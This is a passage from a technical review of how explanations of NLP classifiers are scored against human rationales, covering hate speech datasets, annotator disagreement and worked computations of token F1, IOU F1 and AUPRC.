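They retrained these models with two existing methods that learn from human rationales. *Why Is It Hate Speech?* (Kim, Lee and Sohn, 2022) introduced masked rationale prediction (MRP), which trains BERT first to fill in hidden parts of the annotators' marks and then to classify posts. Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), from Eilertsen and colleagues, trains the model to classify posts while pushing its attention weights towards the marked words. For both methods, the attention weights serve as importance scores.

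Muscato and colleagues call a majority-vote rationale "hard" and a graded one "soft". Three "intermediate" versions fall between them: the union, a random sample of tokens, and the full text. They report results for the best configurations, and the table shows the token F1 and AUPRC scores. Where there were several soft versions, it shows the one with the highest token F1.

| Method | Rationales | HateXplain token F1 | HateXplain AUPRC | HateBRXplain token F1 | HateBRXplain AUPRC |
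|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRP | Hard | 0.504 | 0.745 | 0.552 | 0.607 |
| MRP | Union | 0.534 | 0.239 | 0.479 | 0.502 |
| MRP | Soft | 0.552 | 0.435 | 0.521 | 0.578 |
| SRA | Hard | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| SRA | Union | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| SRA | Random | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
| SRA | Soft | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.655 | 0.814 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer representations generally do better. On these two metrics, that is mostly true for HateXplain, but hard rationales score higher for both methods on HateBRXplain. One possible reason is that the HateBRXplain annotators agreed more, so a majority vote discarded less.

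Oddly, SRA trained on random tokens has almost the same token F1 on HateXplain as SRA trained on the majority's choices, and the highest IOU F1 of any configuration, 0.557. Muscato and colleagues do not specify whether they sampled the random tokens from the whole post or only from words that someone had marked. If they sampled from the whole post, a model could score well on these metrics with very little guidance from the annotators.

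The two metrics can also move in opposite directions. When MRP switches from hard to union rationales on HateXplain, its token F1 rises from 0.504 to 0.534 while its AUPRC falls from 0.745 to 0.239. Ranking the tokens at random would give an AUPRC close to the share of marked tokens, which is around a fifth in HateXplain, so 0.239 is hardly better than chance. Only an unusual ranking would produce both this AUPRC and the higher token F1, such as one that selects many marked words but places them near the bottom of the selection.

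The two rows may not measure the same thing. AUPRC needs a reference that divides tokens into relevant and irrelevant ones, because precision and recall count hits and misses. Muscato and colleagues say their AUPRC uses the soft rationale as "a continuous relevance signal", but give no rule for classifying a value such as 0.33 as relevant or irrelevant. In the review, counting every value above 0 as relevant would give the union, while a cut-off of 0.5 would give the majority. Muscato and colleagues also do not say whether they scored each row against the hard, union or soft reference.

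The hard rows may come from a different evaluation. On HateXplain, the hard MRP and SRA results match those in the earlier paper by Eilertsen and colleagues to three decimal places, including accuracy, token F1, AUPRC and the two faithfulness metrics. The earlier SRA figures are averages over five training runs, but Muscato and colleagues describe using one fixed random seed. Muscato and colleagues therefore seem to have copied the hard results and computed the others themselves. MRP's IOU F1 also jumps from 0.141 with hard rationales to 0.495 with the union, although token F1 barely changes. This could easily happen if the two teams calculated IOU F1 differently.

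Comparing only the new results is safer. On HateXplain, SRA with random rationales has a token F1 of 0.635 and an AUPRC of 0.681. One of the soft versions left out of the table has a much lower token F1, 0.474, but a higher AUPRC, 0.725. So the disagreement between the metrics probably doesn't depend on the copied figures, although the uncertainty about the references remains. Across roughly ten configurations per dataset, the correlation between token F1 and AUPRC was 0.50 on HateXplain and 0.65 on HateBRXplain.

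No single method was best on all the other metrics either. MRP had the best accuracy on both datasets, while SRA had the best plausibility scores. To measure faithfulness, Muscato and colleagues added soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which weaken each token in proportion to its score instead of deleting it, and MRP did better on these.

For one HateXplain post, the choice of reference determines which of two models scores higher. The post's three annotators marked nine different words in total, six of which were each marked by at least two annotators. The SRA model trained on hard rationales selected exactly those six words, while a model trained on soft rationales selected all nine. Each model has an F1 of 1 when the reference matches the type of rationale it was trained on, and 0.8 with the other reference. The only annotator who marked "idiot" had labeled the post offensive,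 while the other two had labeled it hate speech, so they may have been explaining different judgments.

### Is disagreement noise?

Majority voting makes most sense if annotators are all looking for the same evidence and sometimes miss it. Rehman and colleagues take roughly this view. They considered consistency crucial for data that would support explainable models, so the 61–80% agreement in their first rounds was not enough. Some disagreement clearly comes from error rather than a different interpretation, as with the Mechanical Turk workers who marked only the first word of every text.

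Sen and colleagues argue that researchers cannot dismiss all disagreement this way. Annotators interpret a text in light of their own experience, especially when the label is a contested concept such as sexism. Researchers often remove texts with low agreement from training data, but they may need those texts to understand the full range of the concept. Muscato and colleagues also think variation reflects different perspectives, though they accept that some of it comes from mistakes and unreliable annotators.

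A small study by Muscato and colleagues suggests that people disagree more about some texts than others. Five people rated a model's explanations of 40 HateXplain posts from 1 to 5. For one openly abusive post, four gave the explanation a 4 for plausibility and the fifth gave it a 3. For a sarcastic post about girls joining the Boy Scouts, the ratings ranged from 1 to 4. The raters judged finished explanations rather than marking words independently, and Muscato and colleagues picked the two posts as contrasting examples.

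An evaluation can accept several rationales as valid and still reject others. In "women are terrible drivers", Sen and colleagues regard "women" and "terrible drivers" as a good rationale for the label "sexist". An annotator who marks only "terrible" misses the generalisation about women, but a union or an average of the annotations would still give that choice some weight.

Sen and colleagues also ask whether the same person would give the same explanation twice. Having the same people annotate the same texts again would help to settle the dispute. If their second attempts differ from their first as much as they differ from other people's, most of the disagreement is noise. If they mark nearly the same words each time but still differ from one another, averaging their annotations hides real differences of opinion. We can't use the agreement figures above to distinguish these cases because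 they all compare different people.

Whether a disagreement between annotators reflects a mistake probably depends on the task. If the rationale for "mentions a person" is the person's name, an annotator who misses the name has made a mistake. It is much harder to say which words make a sarcastic post hateful.

### Do groups of annotators mark different words?

If a text has several valid rationales, a majority vote favours the one most common among the annotators. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, tested whether annotators' rationales differ by age and ethnicity. They recruited equal numbers of Black, Latino and white annotators, half under 36 and half over 37. After exclusions, 744 people had annotated about ten texts each from SST-2, CoS-E or DynaSent, a sentiment dataset that includes customer reviews.

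Annotators chose a label themselves and then marked the words that supported it. One person from each of the six groups annotated each text. Jakobsen and colleagues used only texts on which all six people chose the same label, to avoid comparing explanations of different labels. This left 209 texts from DynaSent, 152 from SST-2 and 161 from CoS-E.

White annotators' rationales were on average closer to those of the other groups. Young Black annotators' rationales were further from the rest, especially on the sentiment datasets. Jakobsen and colleagues also compared each group's marks with explanations of 16 models. For explanations made by passing the prediction score back through the network to the input words, the average token F1 was 0.29, and the average gap between a model's best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054. On the sentiment datasets, explanations generally matched older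 annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, except for white annotators on SST-2. CoS-E showed no large group differences.

A gap of 0.054 is almost a fifth of the average score, so the choice of annotators can matter when methods have similar scores. The gap would also be easy to miss, because how well a model predicted a group's labels did not indicate how well its explanations matched that group's rationales.

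But the study can't show how much of the difference is due to group membership. Each text had only one annotator per group, so we can't check whether two young Black annotators agree with each other more than with anyone else. Rationale length could also contribute to the difference. For each group, Jakobsen and colleagues selected the same share of tokens as the group marked on average, and larger selections and references overlap more by chance.

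Many people whom the recruitment platform listed as Latino or Hispanic described themselves as white in the survey. Jakobsen and colleagues replaced participants whose answers didn't match the platform's listing, but noted that a mismatch isn't necessarily an error, because people often identify with more than one ethnicity. They published the replaced participants' annotations with the rest, so other researchers can repeat the comparison with them included or combine the marks differently.

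## Computing token-level F1 and IOU F1

Once each text has a single reference rationale, computing token-level F1 takes six steps. The researcher lines up the model's word pieces with the annotated words, chooses which class to explain, decides how to treat negative scores, selects tokens with a cut-off, counts the matches to calculate F1, and averages over texts. The F1 formula is fixed, but every other step involves a choice that can change the result.

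Two software libraries automate the procedure. The Python library *ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022) runs four explanation methods on a classifier and scores the explanations with six metrics, three for faithfulness and three for plausibility. EvalxNLP is a similar library, and its *Evaluation Metrics* documentation page gives the formulas it uses. Both are useful because code and formulas specify details that papers often leave out.

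### Lining up word pieces with words

Annotators mark whole words, but many models split words into smaller pieces, each with its own importance score. Suppose a model splits "moving" into "mov" and "ing", with scores of 0.38 and 0.12. The researcher can either extend the annotator's mark to both pieces or combine the two scores into one for the whole word.

Attanasio and colleagues count every piece of a marked word as marked, so the reference rationale in the example has four tokens instead of three. The three highest-scoring pieces are "mov", "slow" and "truly". F1 falls from 0.67 with whole words to 0.57 with pieces, although the explanation is no worse. A word that splits into many pieces also counts several times, and models tend to split rare and misspelt words the most.

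Combining the scores avoids this, but the result depends on the method. The two pieces sum to 0.50, which keeps "moving" in first place. Their average is 0.25, which puts it behind "slow" at 0.30. If the cut-off keeps only one token, the sum gives an F1 of 0.50 and the average gives 0. Summing favours words with many pieces, while averaging penalises words in which one piece has most of the score. Whole words are still the better unit because annotators judged words, and because the same reference then works for two models that split the text differently.

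Models also add special markers, which annotators never saw, to the start and end of the input. The ferret code removes them before the comparison. Otherwise, a marker with a high score would take a real word's place in the selection.

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, but the film reviews in ERASER average 774. DeYoung and colleagues fed the rest of the text to BERT as a new sequence and joined the results. A simpler system cuts the text off, which leaves any marked words after that point without scores. Counting those words as misses penalizes the explanation for text the model never received, but dropping them makes the reference depend on the model.

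### Which class to explain

An explanation has to be computed for a specific class, since evidence for "positive" is usually evidence against "negative". Human rationales support the correct label. The choice of class is easy when the model predicts that label, but when the model is wrong, there is no reference rationale for the label it predicted.

Attanasio and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!", which their sentiment model gives a 92% probability of being positive. (The paper's prose swaps the two labels, but the printed probabilities are clear.) SHAP gives each "great" a score of 0.35 for the positive class and gives "nap" almost nothing. An annotator explaining why the sentence is negative would surely mark "nap". SHAP would therefore score poorly against the annotation, even though it may have described the model's mistake accurately.

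A researcher could explain the correct class instead, so that the explanation and the reference concern the same label, but the importance scores would then describe evidence for a label the model did not predict. The cleanest solution is to leave out the misclassified texts. Because two models make different mistakes, a comparison between them should use only the texts that both classified correctly. Otherwise a model could score higher because its errors removed the harder texts.

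Some texts have more than one correct label. An abstract in INAS, the collection of research on invasive species, can address several hypotheses, each with its own evidence. Methods that produce one set of scores per text can't separate this evidence. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, a descendant of Lei and colleagues' generator-and-encoder design, which gives one rationale per text, reaches a token F1 of 0.508 on film reviews, well above the 0.371 of Integrated Gradients. On INAS it reaches only 0.270, while Integrated Gradients reaches 0.318. The paper attributes much of this change to the lack of class-specific rationales, but that can't be the whole reason, because a method called CAR produces a separate rationale for each class and still reaches only 0.280 on INAS.

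Choosing what to explain is even harder when a model generates text, because it makes a new prediction for every output token. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, studied translation into French, where "they" becomes "ils" or "elles" depending on the gender of the people mentioned in an earlier sentence. Their method first finds the output tokens whose probabilities change when the model can see the earlier sentences. It then scores the words in those sentences by how much they influence each of these tokens, such as the choice of "elles" over "ils". The comparison with human marks comes after both steps.

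### What to do with negative scores

The importance scores in the invented review are unsigned. Suppose a signed method gave the same scores except for "slow", which gets −0.30 because it counts against "positive". If the researcher ranks words by the absolute value of their scores, the top two are still "moving" and "slow", and F1 is 0.40. Keeping only positive scores makes the top two "moving" and "truly", which raises F1 to 0.80.

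Keeping only positive scores makes sense because the annotators marked evidence for the label. Attanasio et al. and EvalxNLP both describe this rule, and the ferret code offers it as an option. But it gives signed methods an advantage over unsigned basic gradients, whose scores don't show whether words like "slow" and "moving" count for or against the label. This advantage may explain part of the gap between two methods.

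The rule can also leave too few words to select. In the "nap" example, one version of Integrated Gradients gives all seven tokens negative scores for the positive class. With the positive-only option on, ferret has no tokens to select and returns a score of 0.

### Counting the matches

Write k for the number of selected tokens, r for the number of tokens in the reference rationale, and h for the number that are in both. Precision is h/k and recall is h/r. F1 is their harmonic mean:

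F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2h ÷ (k + r)

With the original unsigned scores and k = 3, precision and recall both equal the F1 of 0.67 found earlier. The table shows the effect of increasing k.

| k | Token added | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 | Highest possible F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | moving | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | slow | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
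| 3 | truly | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 4 | but | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 5 | start | 2 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 6 | ending | 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

F1 moves up and down between 0.40 and 0.67 while the importance scores stay the same. The last column gives the F1 of a perfect ranking, one that puts all three marked words first. The number of matches can't exceed k or r, so:

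highest possible F1 = 2 × min(k, r) ÷ (k + r)

The highest possible F1 is 1 only when the selection and the reference have the same length. The explanation gets the same F1 at k = 3 and k = 6. That is the best score any ranking could get at k = 6, but a perfect ranking would have scored 1 at k = 3.

### Choosing a cut-off

The most common way to select tokens from importance scores is to keep the top K, where K is the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. DeYoung and colleagues proposed this rule only for the faithfulness metrics in ERASER, but Attanasio and colleagues and EvalxNLP also use it to measure agreement with human rationales.

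A fixed K is the same for every explanation method, but it suits only texts whose rationales are close to the average length. Suppose one text has a one-token rationale and another has a five-token rationale, so K, their average, is 3. Even a perfect ranking gets an F1 of only 0.50 on the first and 0.75 on the second, an average of 0.625. Datasets with widely varying rationale lengths therefore produce lower scores, however good the explanations are.

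The average also depends on which rationales the researcher measures. In ERASER's film reviews, the training rationales cover about 9% of the text, while the exhaustive rationales that DeYoung and colleagues collected for 50 validation reviews cover 19%. In a review of 774 tokens, those percentages come to about 72 and 148 tokens. If a researcher sets K to 72 and the reference has 148 tokens, F1 can't exceed about 0.65.

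A second rule gives each text its own k, equal to the length of its reference rationale. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* reports this as "discrete" token F1. Precision, recall and F1 are then always equal, and a perfect ranking always scores 1. But the rule uses information that would be missing for a new text, where nobody knows how many words an annotator would mark. This does little harm when every method compared gets the same help, but it matters if one of them has to determine how much to select, as the models by Lei and colleagues do.

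Researchers can also select a percentage of each text. The same paper averages F1 over 19 cut-offs, from the top 5% of tokens to the top 95%, so the result doesn't depend on a single percentage, but the scores are harder to interpret. If annotators marked 30% of a text, a perfect ranking would average only about 0.67, because most of the 19 selections are much too short or much too long. On the film reviews, a model trained on human rationales gets 0.514 by this measure and 0.626 with the true rationale lengths. The paper's own method gets 0.466 and 0.544. Both measures rank the two methods in the same order, but a reader who compared 0.514 from one paper with 0.626 from another would mistake the difference in measure for an improvement.

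Other rules use the importance scores themselves. The simplest keeps every token that scores above a fixed threshold, an option ferret supports for its faithfulness metrics. A fixed threshold is hard to apply across methods that use different scales. It can also fail within a single method. For example, attention weights add up to 1, so they tend to be smaller in longer texts.

A threshold can instead adapt to each text. Sarti and colleagues use a "selector", for example a statistical threshold that picks out unusually high scores. In the invented review, keeping every token above the mean score of 0.147 selects four tokens, for an F1 of 0.57. Requiring a score at least one standard deviation above the mean selects two, for an F1 of 0.40. Such rules do not require the length of the human rationale, but they favor methods whose scores happen to be spread in a way that suits the threshold.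 ExpNet, the small network that Mihaila trained on rationales, learns its own cut-off from human or machine-written marks.

The median is a poor threshold when rationales are short. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, use it to compare how well explanations of hate speech classifiers match human rationales for posts about different groups. They keep every token whose score is at least the median for its post, so they select at least half the post. HateXplain's annotators marked about 19% of the words. If a selection covers half of a post and the rationale covers 19% of it, F1 can't exceed 0.55.

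Talukdar and colleagues also set negative scores to zero before they find the median. When more than half of the tokens in a post have negative scores, the median becomes zero and every token is at or above it, so the rule as written selects the whole post. The selection then loses the distinction between a few words scored strongly in favour of the label and many scored slightly against it. This affects only their secondary metric, because their main results use AUPRC, which doesn't need a cut-off.

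The best rule depends on the purpose. For comparing rankings, the true length is the most informative, provided the researcher reports using it. To estimate how well a method would highlight evidence in new texts, the researcher has to fix the rule without looking at the test rationales. In either case, every method needs the same rule, and a short table of F1 at several values of k would show whether the best-scoring method depends on k.

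### Averaging over texts

Researchers can compute F1 for each text and take the mean (macro-averaging), or count the matches, selected tokens and reference tokens across all texts and compute F1 once from the three totals (micro-averaging, or pooling). The example below has one text with a short rationale and one with a long one.

| | Selected | In the reference | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
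|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Second text | 3 | 20 | 3 | 1.000 | 0.150 | 0.261 |
| Mean over texts | | | | 0.833 | 0.408 | 0.464 |
| Pooled | 6 | 23 | 5 | 0.833 | 0.217 | 0.345 |

The mean F1 is 0.464 and the pooled F1 is 0.345. The second text dominates the pooled figure because it supplies 20 of the 23 reference tokens. The mean measures how well a typical text's explanation matches the reference, while pooling measures how well the method finds marked tokens across the dataset. The mean is the more natural choice for judging explanations that people will read one at a time. EvalxNLP uses it, and ferret uses it by default but also offers pooling. Mihaila's 0.66 for Claude's rationales on SST-2 is pooled, so it isn't directly comparable with a mean over texts.

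The F1 of 0.464 in the third row of the table is an average of F1 scores. Computing F1 from the mean precision and mean recall instead gives 0.548, the harmonic mean of 0.833 and 0.408. ERASER's figures for human agreement show the same gap. For BoolQ, DeYoung and colleagues report a precision of 0.647, a recall of 0.726 and an F1 of 0.617, but the harmonic mean of that precision and recall is 0.684. The two F1 values differ because they averaged each measure separately. Readers therefore can't reconstruct a paper's F1 from its precision and recall unless they know how the paper averaged them.

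### Texts with an empty rationale

If the annotators marked nothing in a text, recall is undefined, and the ferret code sets F1 to 0 whatever the explanation selects. Suppose six of ten posts have rationales and a mean F1 of 0.50, and the other four are harmless posts with no marks. The mean F1 is 0.50 if the harmless posts are left out and 0.30 if they count as 0.

A scorer can also treat an empty selection as correct when the reference is empty. RPI's *compute iou*, a script for scoring citations in generated sentences, assigns 1.0 when neither the output nor the reference contains a citation. Under this convention, a method that selected nothing for the four harmless posts in the example above would average 0.70. The convention suits methods that can select no tokens when a text contains no evidence, but it doesn't help a top-K rule, which always selects K tokens if enough are available.

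Pooling does not remove the problem, because each harmless post adds K selected tokens that cannot match any rationale, which lowers precision for the whole dataset. The clearest option is usually to leave these posts out and report how many there were.

### Several formulas called IOU F1

Token F1 ignores whether the selected words are next to each other. Annotators often mark whole phrases, and a reader may find an unbroken phrase more useful than scattered words from it. IOU F1 is meant to measure how well a method recovers phrases. It uses intersection over union (IOU), a measure from computer vision that divides the overlap of two regions by the total area they cover.

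In ERASER, the regions are spans, or unbroken runs of tokens. DeYoung and colleagues count a selected span as a match if its IOU with some reference span is above 0.5. Precision is the share of selected spans that match, recall is the share of reference spans that the method found, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

At k = 3, the selection in the invented review forms two spans, "slow" and "truly moving". The reference also has two, "ending" and "truly moving". "Truly moving" matches exactly and the other two spans do not overlap, so precision, recall and IOU F1 are all 0.5.

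A small gap in the selected text can lower IOU F1 much more than token F1. Suppose the annotator marks "one of the best films of the year" and the method selects every word except "films". Token F1 is 0.93. But the gap splits the selection into "one of the best", which covers exactly half of the marked phrase, and "of the year", which covers three-eighths. Neither passes the threshold, so IOU F1 is 0.

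Other papers and libraries use similar names for different calculations. ferret reports the overlap ratio between all the selected tokens and all the reference tokens, without a threshold. It calls this IOU, but Talukdar and colleagues call the same ratio "IOU-F1". EvalxNLP also compares whole selections, but its "IOU-F1" is the share of texts in which the ratio is at least 0.5. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* compares individual spans, without a threshold. It finds the best overlap for each selected span and each reference span, averages these to get precision and recall, and combines the two.

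The table applies these formulas to the invented review at three cut-offs.

| Formula | Source | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 over spans, with a match above 0.5 | DeYoung and colleagues | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| F1 from average best overlaps of spans | *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Overlap ratio of whole selections | ferret, Talukdar and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
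| 1 if that ratio is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | EvalxNLP | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Token F1, for comparison | | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

At k = 3 the overlap ratio is exactly 0.5, since two tokens are in both sets and four are in at least one. The score is 1 under EvalxNLP's threshold of "at least 0.5", but it would be 0 under a threshold of "more than 0.5". Ratios of exactly 0.5 are common enough in short texts for the choice of threshold to matter.

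The overlap ratio of whole selections contains no information about phrases. In the earlier notation it is h ÷ (k + r − h), and converting it to an F1 gives:

2 × IOU ÷ (1 + IOU) = 2h ÷ (k + r)

For any single text, the overlap ratio and token F1 put explanations in the same order, and an overlap ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a token F1 of 2/3. EvalxNLP's "IOU-F1" is therefore the share of texts with a token F1 of at least 2/3.

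Token F1 and overlap scores can still rank methods differently when averaged over several texts. Suppose method A has token F1 scores of 1 and 0 on two texts, and method B has 0.6 on both. B has the higher mean, 0.60 to 0.50. Converting the scores to overlap ratios lowers B's to 0.43 each and leaves A's at 1 and 0, so A leads by 0.50 to 0.43. With EvalxNLP's threshold, A leads by 0.50 to 0. The rankings differ because the measures reward uneven performance differently, not because A is better at finding phrases.

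### When the two metrics disagree

With ERASER's span matching, we can learn something about phrases from a disagreement. DeYoung and colleagues tested Lei and colleagues' model design on film reviews, with and without human rationales in training. They also tested two pipelines that select sentences and then classify the review from those sentences alone.

| Model | Trained on human rationales | IOU F1 | Token F1 |
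|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design | Yes | 0.124 | 0.285 |
| Lei and colleagues' design | No | 0.012 | 0.322 |
| Sentence pipeline with BERT | Yes | 0.075 | 0.145 |
| Sentence pipeline without BERT | Yes | 0.063 | 0.139 |

The model that never saw a human rationale has the best token F1 of the four and the worst IOU F1. It probably picked many of the right words but scattered them, while training on human marks taught the supervised version of the same design to select longer phrases. The exhaustive marks in the validation reviews average nearly 13 tokens, so isolated words can rarely cover more than half of one. In e-SNLI, where a marked span averages fewer than two tokens, the supervised version's two scores are nearly equal, at 0.693 and 0.692.

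Newer models show the same kind of reversal. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, the model trained on human rationales scores higher than the paper's own method on film reviews in token F1 (0.626 compared with 0.544) but lower in span overlap (0.169 compared with 0.195). Both comparisons use the true rationale lengths. The paper's method is designed to favour long spans, while the supervised model learned from the sparser marks in the training reviews. In the same paper, two post-hoc methods nearly tie in token F1, with Shapley value sampling at 0.426 and MaRC at 0.423. MaRC, which also favours long spans, has almost six times the span overlap (0.118 compared with 0.020).

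The HateXplain results of Muscato and colleagues are harder to interpret. SRA trained on random tokens has the highest IOU F1 but a lower token F1 than the best soft version. The researchers describe IOU F1 as token overlap with a threshold of, for example, 50%, which could mean either ERASER's span matching or EvalxNLP's whole-text rule. If they matched spans, the random-token model may be better at recovering phrases. If they compared whole selections, it may only have more texts above the threshold and more far below it.

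## Computing the area under the precision-recall curve

Token F1 can change with the cut-off even when the importance scores stay the same. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids choosing a cut-off by using all of them. DeYoung and colleagues describe the method as "sweeping a threshold over token scores". This description doesn't specify how to calculate an area from the resulting points, and software packages do it differently. The differences can be very large when many tokens have the same score, but they are small on the invented review, where every token has its own score.

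### From a ranking to an area

The researcher prepares the scores as for token F1, by matching word pieces to words and choosing which class to explain, and then sorts the tokens from highest to lowest score. A cut-off moves down from the top of the list one token at a time. At each step, the researcher computes precision and recall for the tokens above the cut-off and plots them as a point, with recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical. The area under the curve formed by these points is the AUPRC, which lies between 0 and 1.

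Recall rises only when the cut-off passes a reference token. An unmarked token usually lowers precision and leaves recall unchanged, so it adds no width to the plot and therefore no area. The simplest estimate of the area gives each rise in recall the precision at the point where it happens. This estimate is called average precision, and the documentation for scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a widely used Python library, gives it as:

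average precision = sum over all cut-offs of (recall − recall at the previous cut-off) × precision

If a text has r reference tokens and no tied scores, each reference token raises recall by 1/r, so average precision is the mean of the precision values at the reference tokens' ranks.

| Reference token | Rank | Precision at that rank | Recall at that rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| moving | 1 | 1/1 | 1/3 |
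| truly | 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| ending | 6 | 3/6 | 3/3 |

For the invented review, average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 3/6) ÷ 3, or 0.722. The four tokens ranked below "ending" have no effect because recall has already reached 1. A ranking that puts every reference token above all the others scores 1 however long the rationale is, which isn't true of token F1 when the number of selected tokens is fixed.

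Average precision can also change when token F1 does not. Suppose again that a signed method gives "slow" a score of −0.30, which puts it last. "Truly" moves up to rank 2 and "ending" to rank 5, so average precision rises to (1 + 1 + 3/5) ÷ 3, or 0.867. Two of the top three tokens, now "moving", "truly" and "but", are still in the reference rationale, so token F1 at k = 3 stays at 0.667.

Some gradient methods produce one number for each of the hundreds of dimensions in a token's internal representation, and how the researcher combines these into a single score can determine whether that score has a sign. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) compares the mean, which can be negative, with the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squares), which can't. For a token with two dimensions, scored 0.3 and −0.3, the mean is 0 and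 the L2 norm is 0.42. The same gradients can therefore rank a word like "slow" near the bottom or near the top. Zaman and Belinkov found that such choices sometimes had a large effect on how well the scores matched human highlights.

### Steps, straight lines and interpolated counts

Average precision treats the curve as a series of steps. The trapezoidal rule instead joins neighbouring points with straight lines. In the example, each reference token accounts for a third of the width. Precision is 1 throughout the first third. It rises from 1/2, its value after "slow", to 2/3 in the second third, averaging 0.583, and from 2/5 to 1/2 in the last, averaging 0.45. The area is 0.678, compared with 0.722 for the steps.

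Without ties, the straight-line area cannot exceed average precision. Passing a reference token in the ranking either raises precision or leaves it at 1. Average precision uses the value after the token, while the straight-line area averages the values before and after it. The trapezoidal rule "can be too optimistic", as scikit-learn warns, only when tokens are tied, because a single line may then cross a large gap between two points.

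The objection to interpolating a line between points on the precision-recall curve is that no cut-off gives the combinations of precision and recall along it. In *Stepping away from linear interpolation*, Dingwall argues that interpolation should estimate the points that more data would reveal. If a model gives every item the same score, more data reveals no new points, because any cut-off still selects either all the items or none. Dingwall therefore prefers steps, which give each level of recall a precision that some cut-off achieves.

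Another approach interpolates the numbers of correct and incorrect selections and computes precision from them. Suppose that k tokens are above the cut-off, h of them in the reference rationale, and that moving to the next point adds a reference tokens and b unmarked ones. If both kinds arrive at a steady rate, then after a fraction x of the move:

precision = (h + x × a) ÷ (k + x × (a + b))

Precision usually follows a curve between the two points, because x appears in both the numerator and the denominator. A smooth version of this method gives 0.683 for the invented review. It is the default in TensorFlow's *tfma.metrics.AUCPrecisionRecall*, which cites a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich.

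The names of software functions don't reliably show which method they use. scikit-learn replaced straight lines with steps in its average precision function in version 0.19, so old and new results from the same function can differ. ferret still uses straight lines for its AUPRC, because it passes the points from scikit-learn to a general function for computing areas. The attribution library tint has a function called "auprc" that returns average precision. Lightning AI's *Average Precision*, a page of the TorchMetrics documentation, describes average precision as equivalent to AUPRC, and PyTorch's TorchEval code treats the two as names for the same quantity. On the invented review, ferret's method would give 0.678 and tint's 0.722, and if the two scores appeared in different papers, the difference of 0.044 could easily be mistaken for an improvement in the explanations.

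### What happens when scores tie

Tokens with the same score pass a cut-off together, so each group of tied tokens produces one point on the curve. According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.precision_recall_curve* also adds a point with recall 0 and precision 1, where no tokens are selected.

In the extreme case, every token has the same score. The only real cut-off selects the whole text, which gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence p, the share of the text's tokens that are in the reference rationale. Average precision is therefore p, a sensible result for an explanation that contains no information. A straight line from the added point to the real one falls from a precision of 1 to p, so the area under it is (1 + p) ÷ 2. In the invented review, p is 0.3, so the uninformative explanation would have a straight-line area of 0.65, almost as high as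 the real explanation's 0.678.

Partial ties are also a problem. Suppose the signed method sets every score below 0.20 to zero to keep its explanations short. "Moving" and "truly" keep their ranks, and the other eight tokens tie at zero. The table compares the three ways of computing the area.

| Importance scores | Steps (average precision) | Straight lines | Interpolated counts |
|---|---|---|---|
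| Original, unsigned | 0.722 | 0.678 | 0.683 |
| Signed, with "slow" last | 0.867 | 0.850 | 0.851 |
| Signed, with scores below 0.20 set to zero | 0.767 | 0.883 | 0.826 |
| All tokens tied | 0.300 | 0.650 | 0.300 |

Setting the low scores to zero discards the order of eight tokens, yet the straight-line area rises from 0.850 to 0.883. The other two methods correctly give a lower score. But average precision is somewhat too low here, because it gives "ending" the precision at the bottom of the tied group. Averaging over many random orderings of the eight tied tokens would give an average precision of 0.845. Random tie-breaking is a good check whenever ties are common. Breaking ties by position in the text is worse, because a word's rank would then depend on where it appears in the sentence.

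Dingwall gives an example in which straight lines reverse a comparison between two models. One gives all items the same score. The other is slightly informative, giving one positive and one negative item a higher score than the rest. With 100 items, 10 of them positive, the straight-line area is 0.55 for the uninformative model and about 0.35 for the better one. The step-wise areas are 0.10 and 0.14, which rank the models correctly. Dingwall also trained a classifier on data with 5% positives and rounded its scores to the nearest tenth. Rounding increased the straight-line area and reduced the step-wise area.

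Ordinary processing can create ties among importance scores. ferret's positive-only option replaces negative scores with zero before it computes AUPRC, so all the words that count against a label tie. In the "nap" example, one version of Integrated Gradients gave all seven tokens negative scores, and ferret's token F1 was 0. If an annotator had marked only "nap", ferret's straight-line AUPRC with this option would be 0.57.

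Models can also produce scores that nearly tie. *Finding the Needle in a Haystack* (2023) examines a method that passes each token's score through a logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. On long documents, most of the scores were close to 1. The suspected reason is that training adjusts only the highest and lowest scores in each document, and on average only 5% of tokens received any training signal. Scores that differ only in the seventh decimal place can still be ranked, but rounding can make them tie exactly. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the logistic function returns exactly 1 once its input passes about 17.

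### A puzzling result in ERASER

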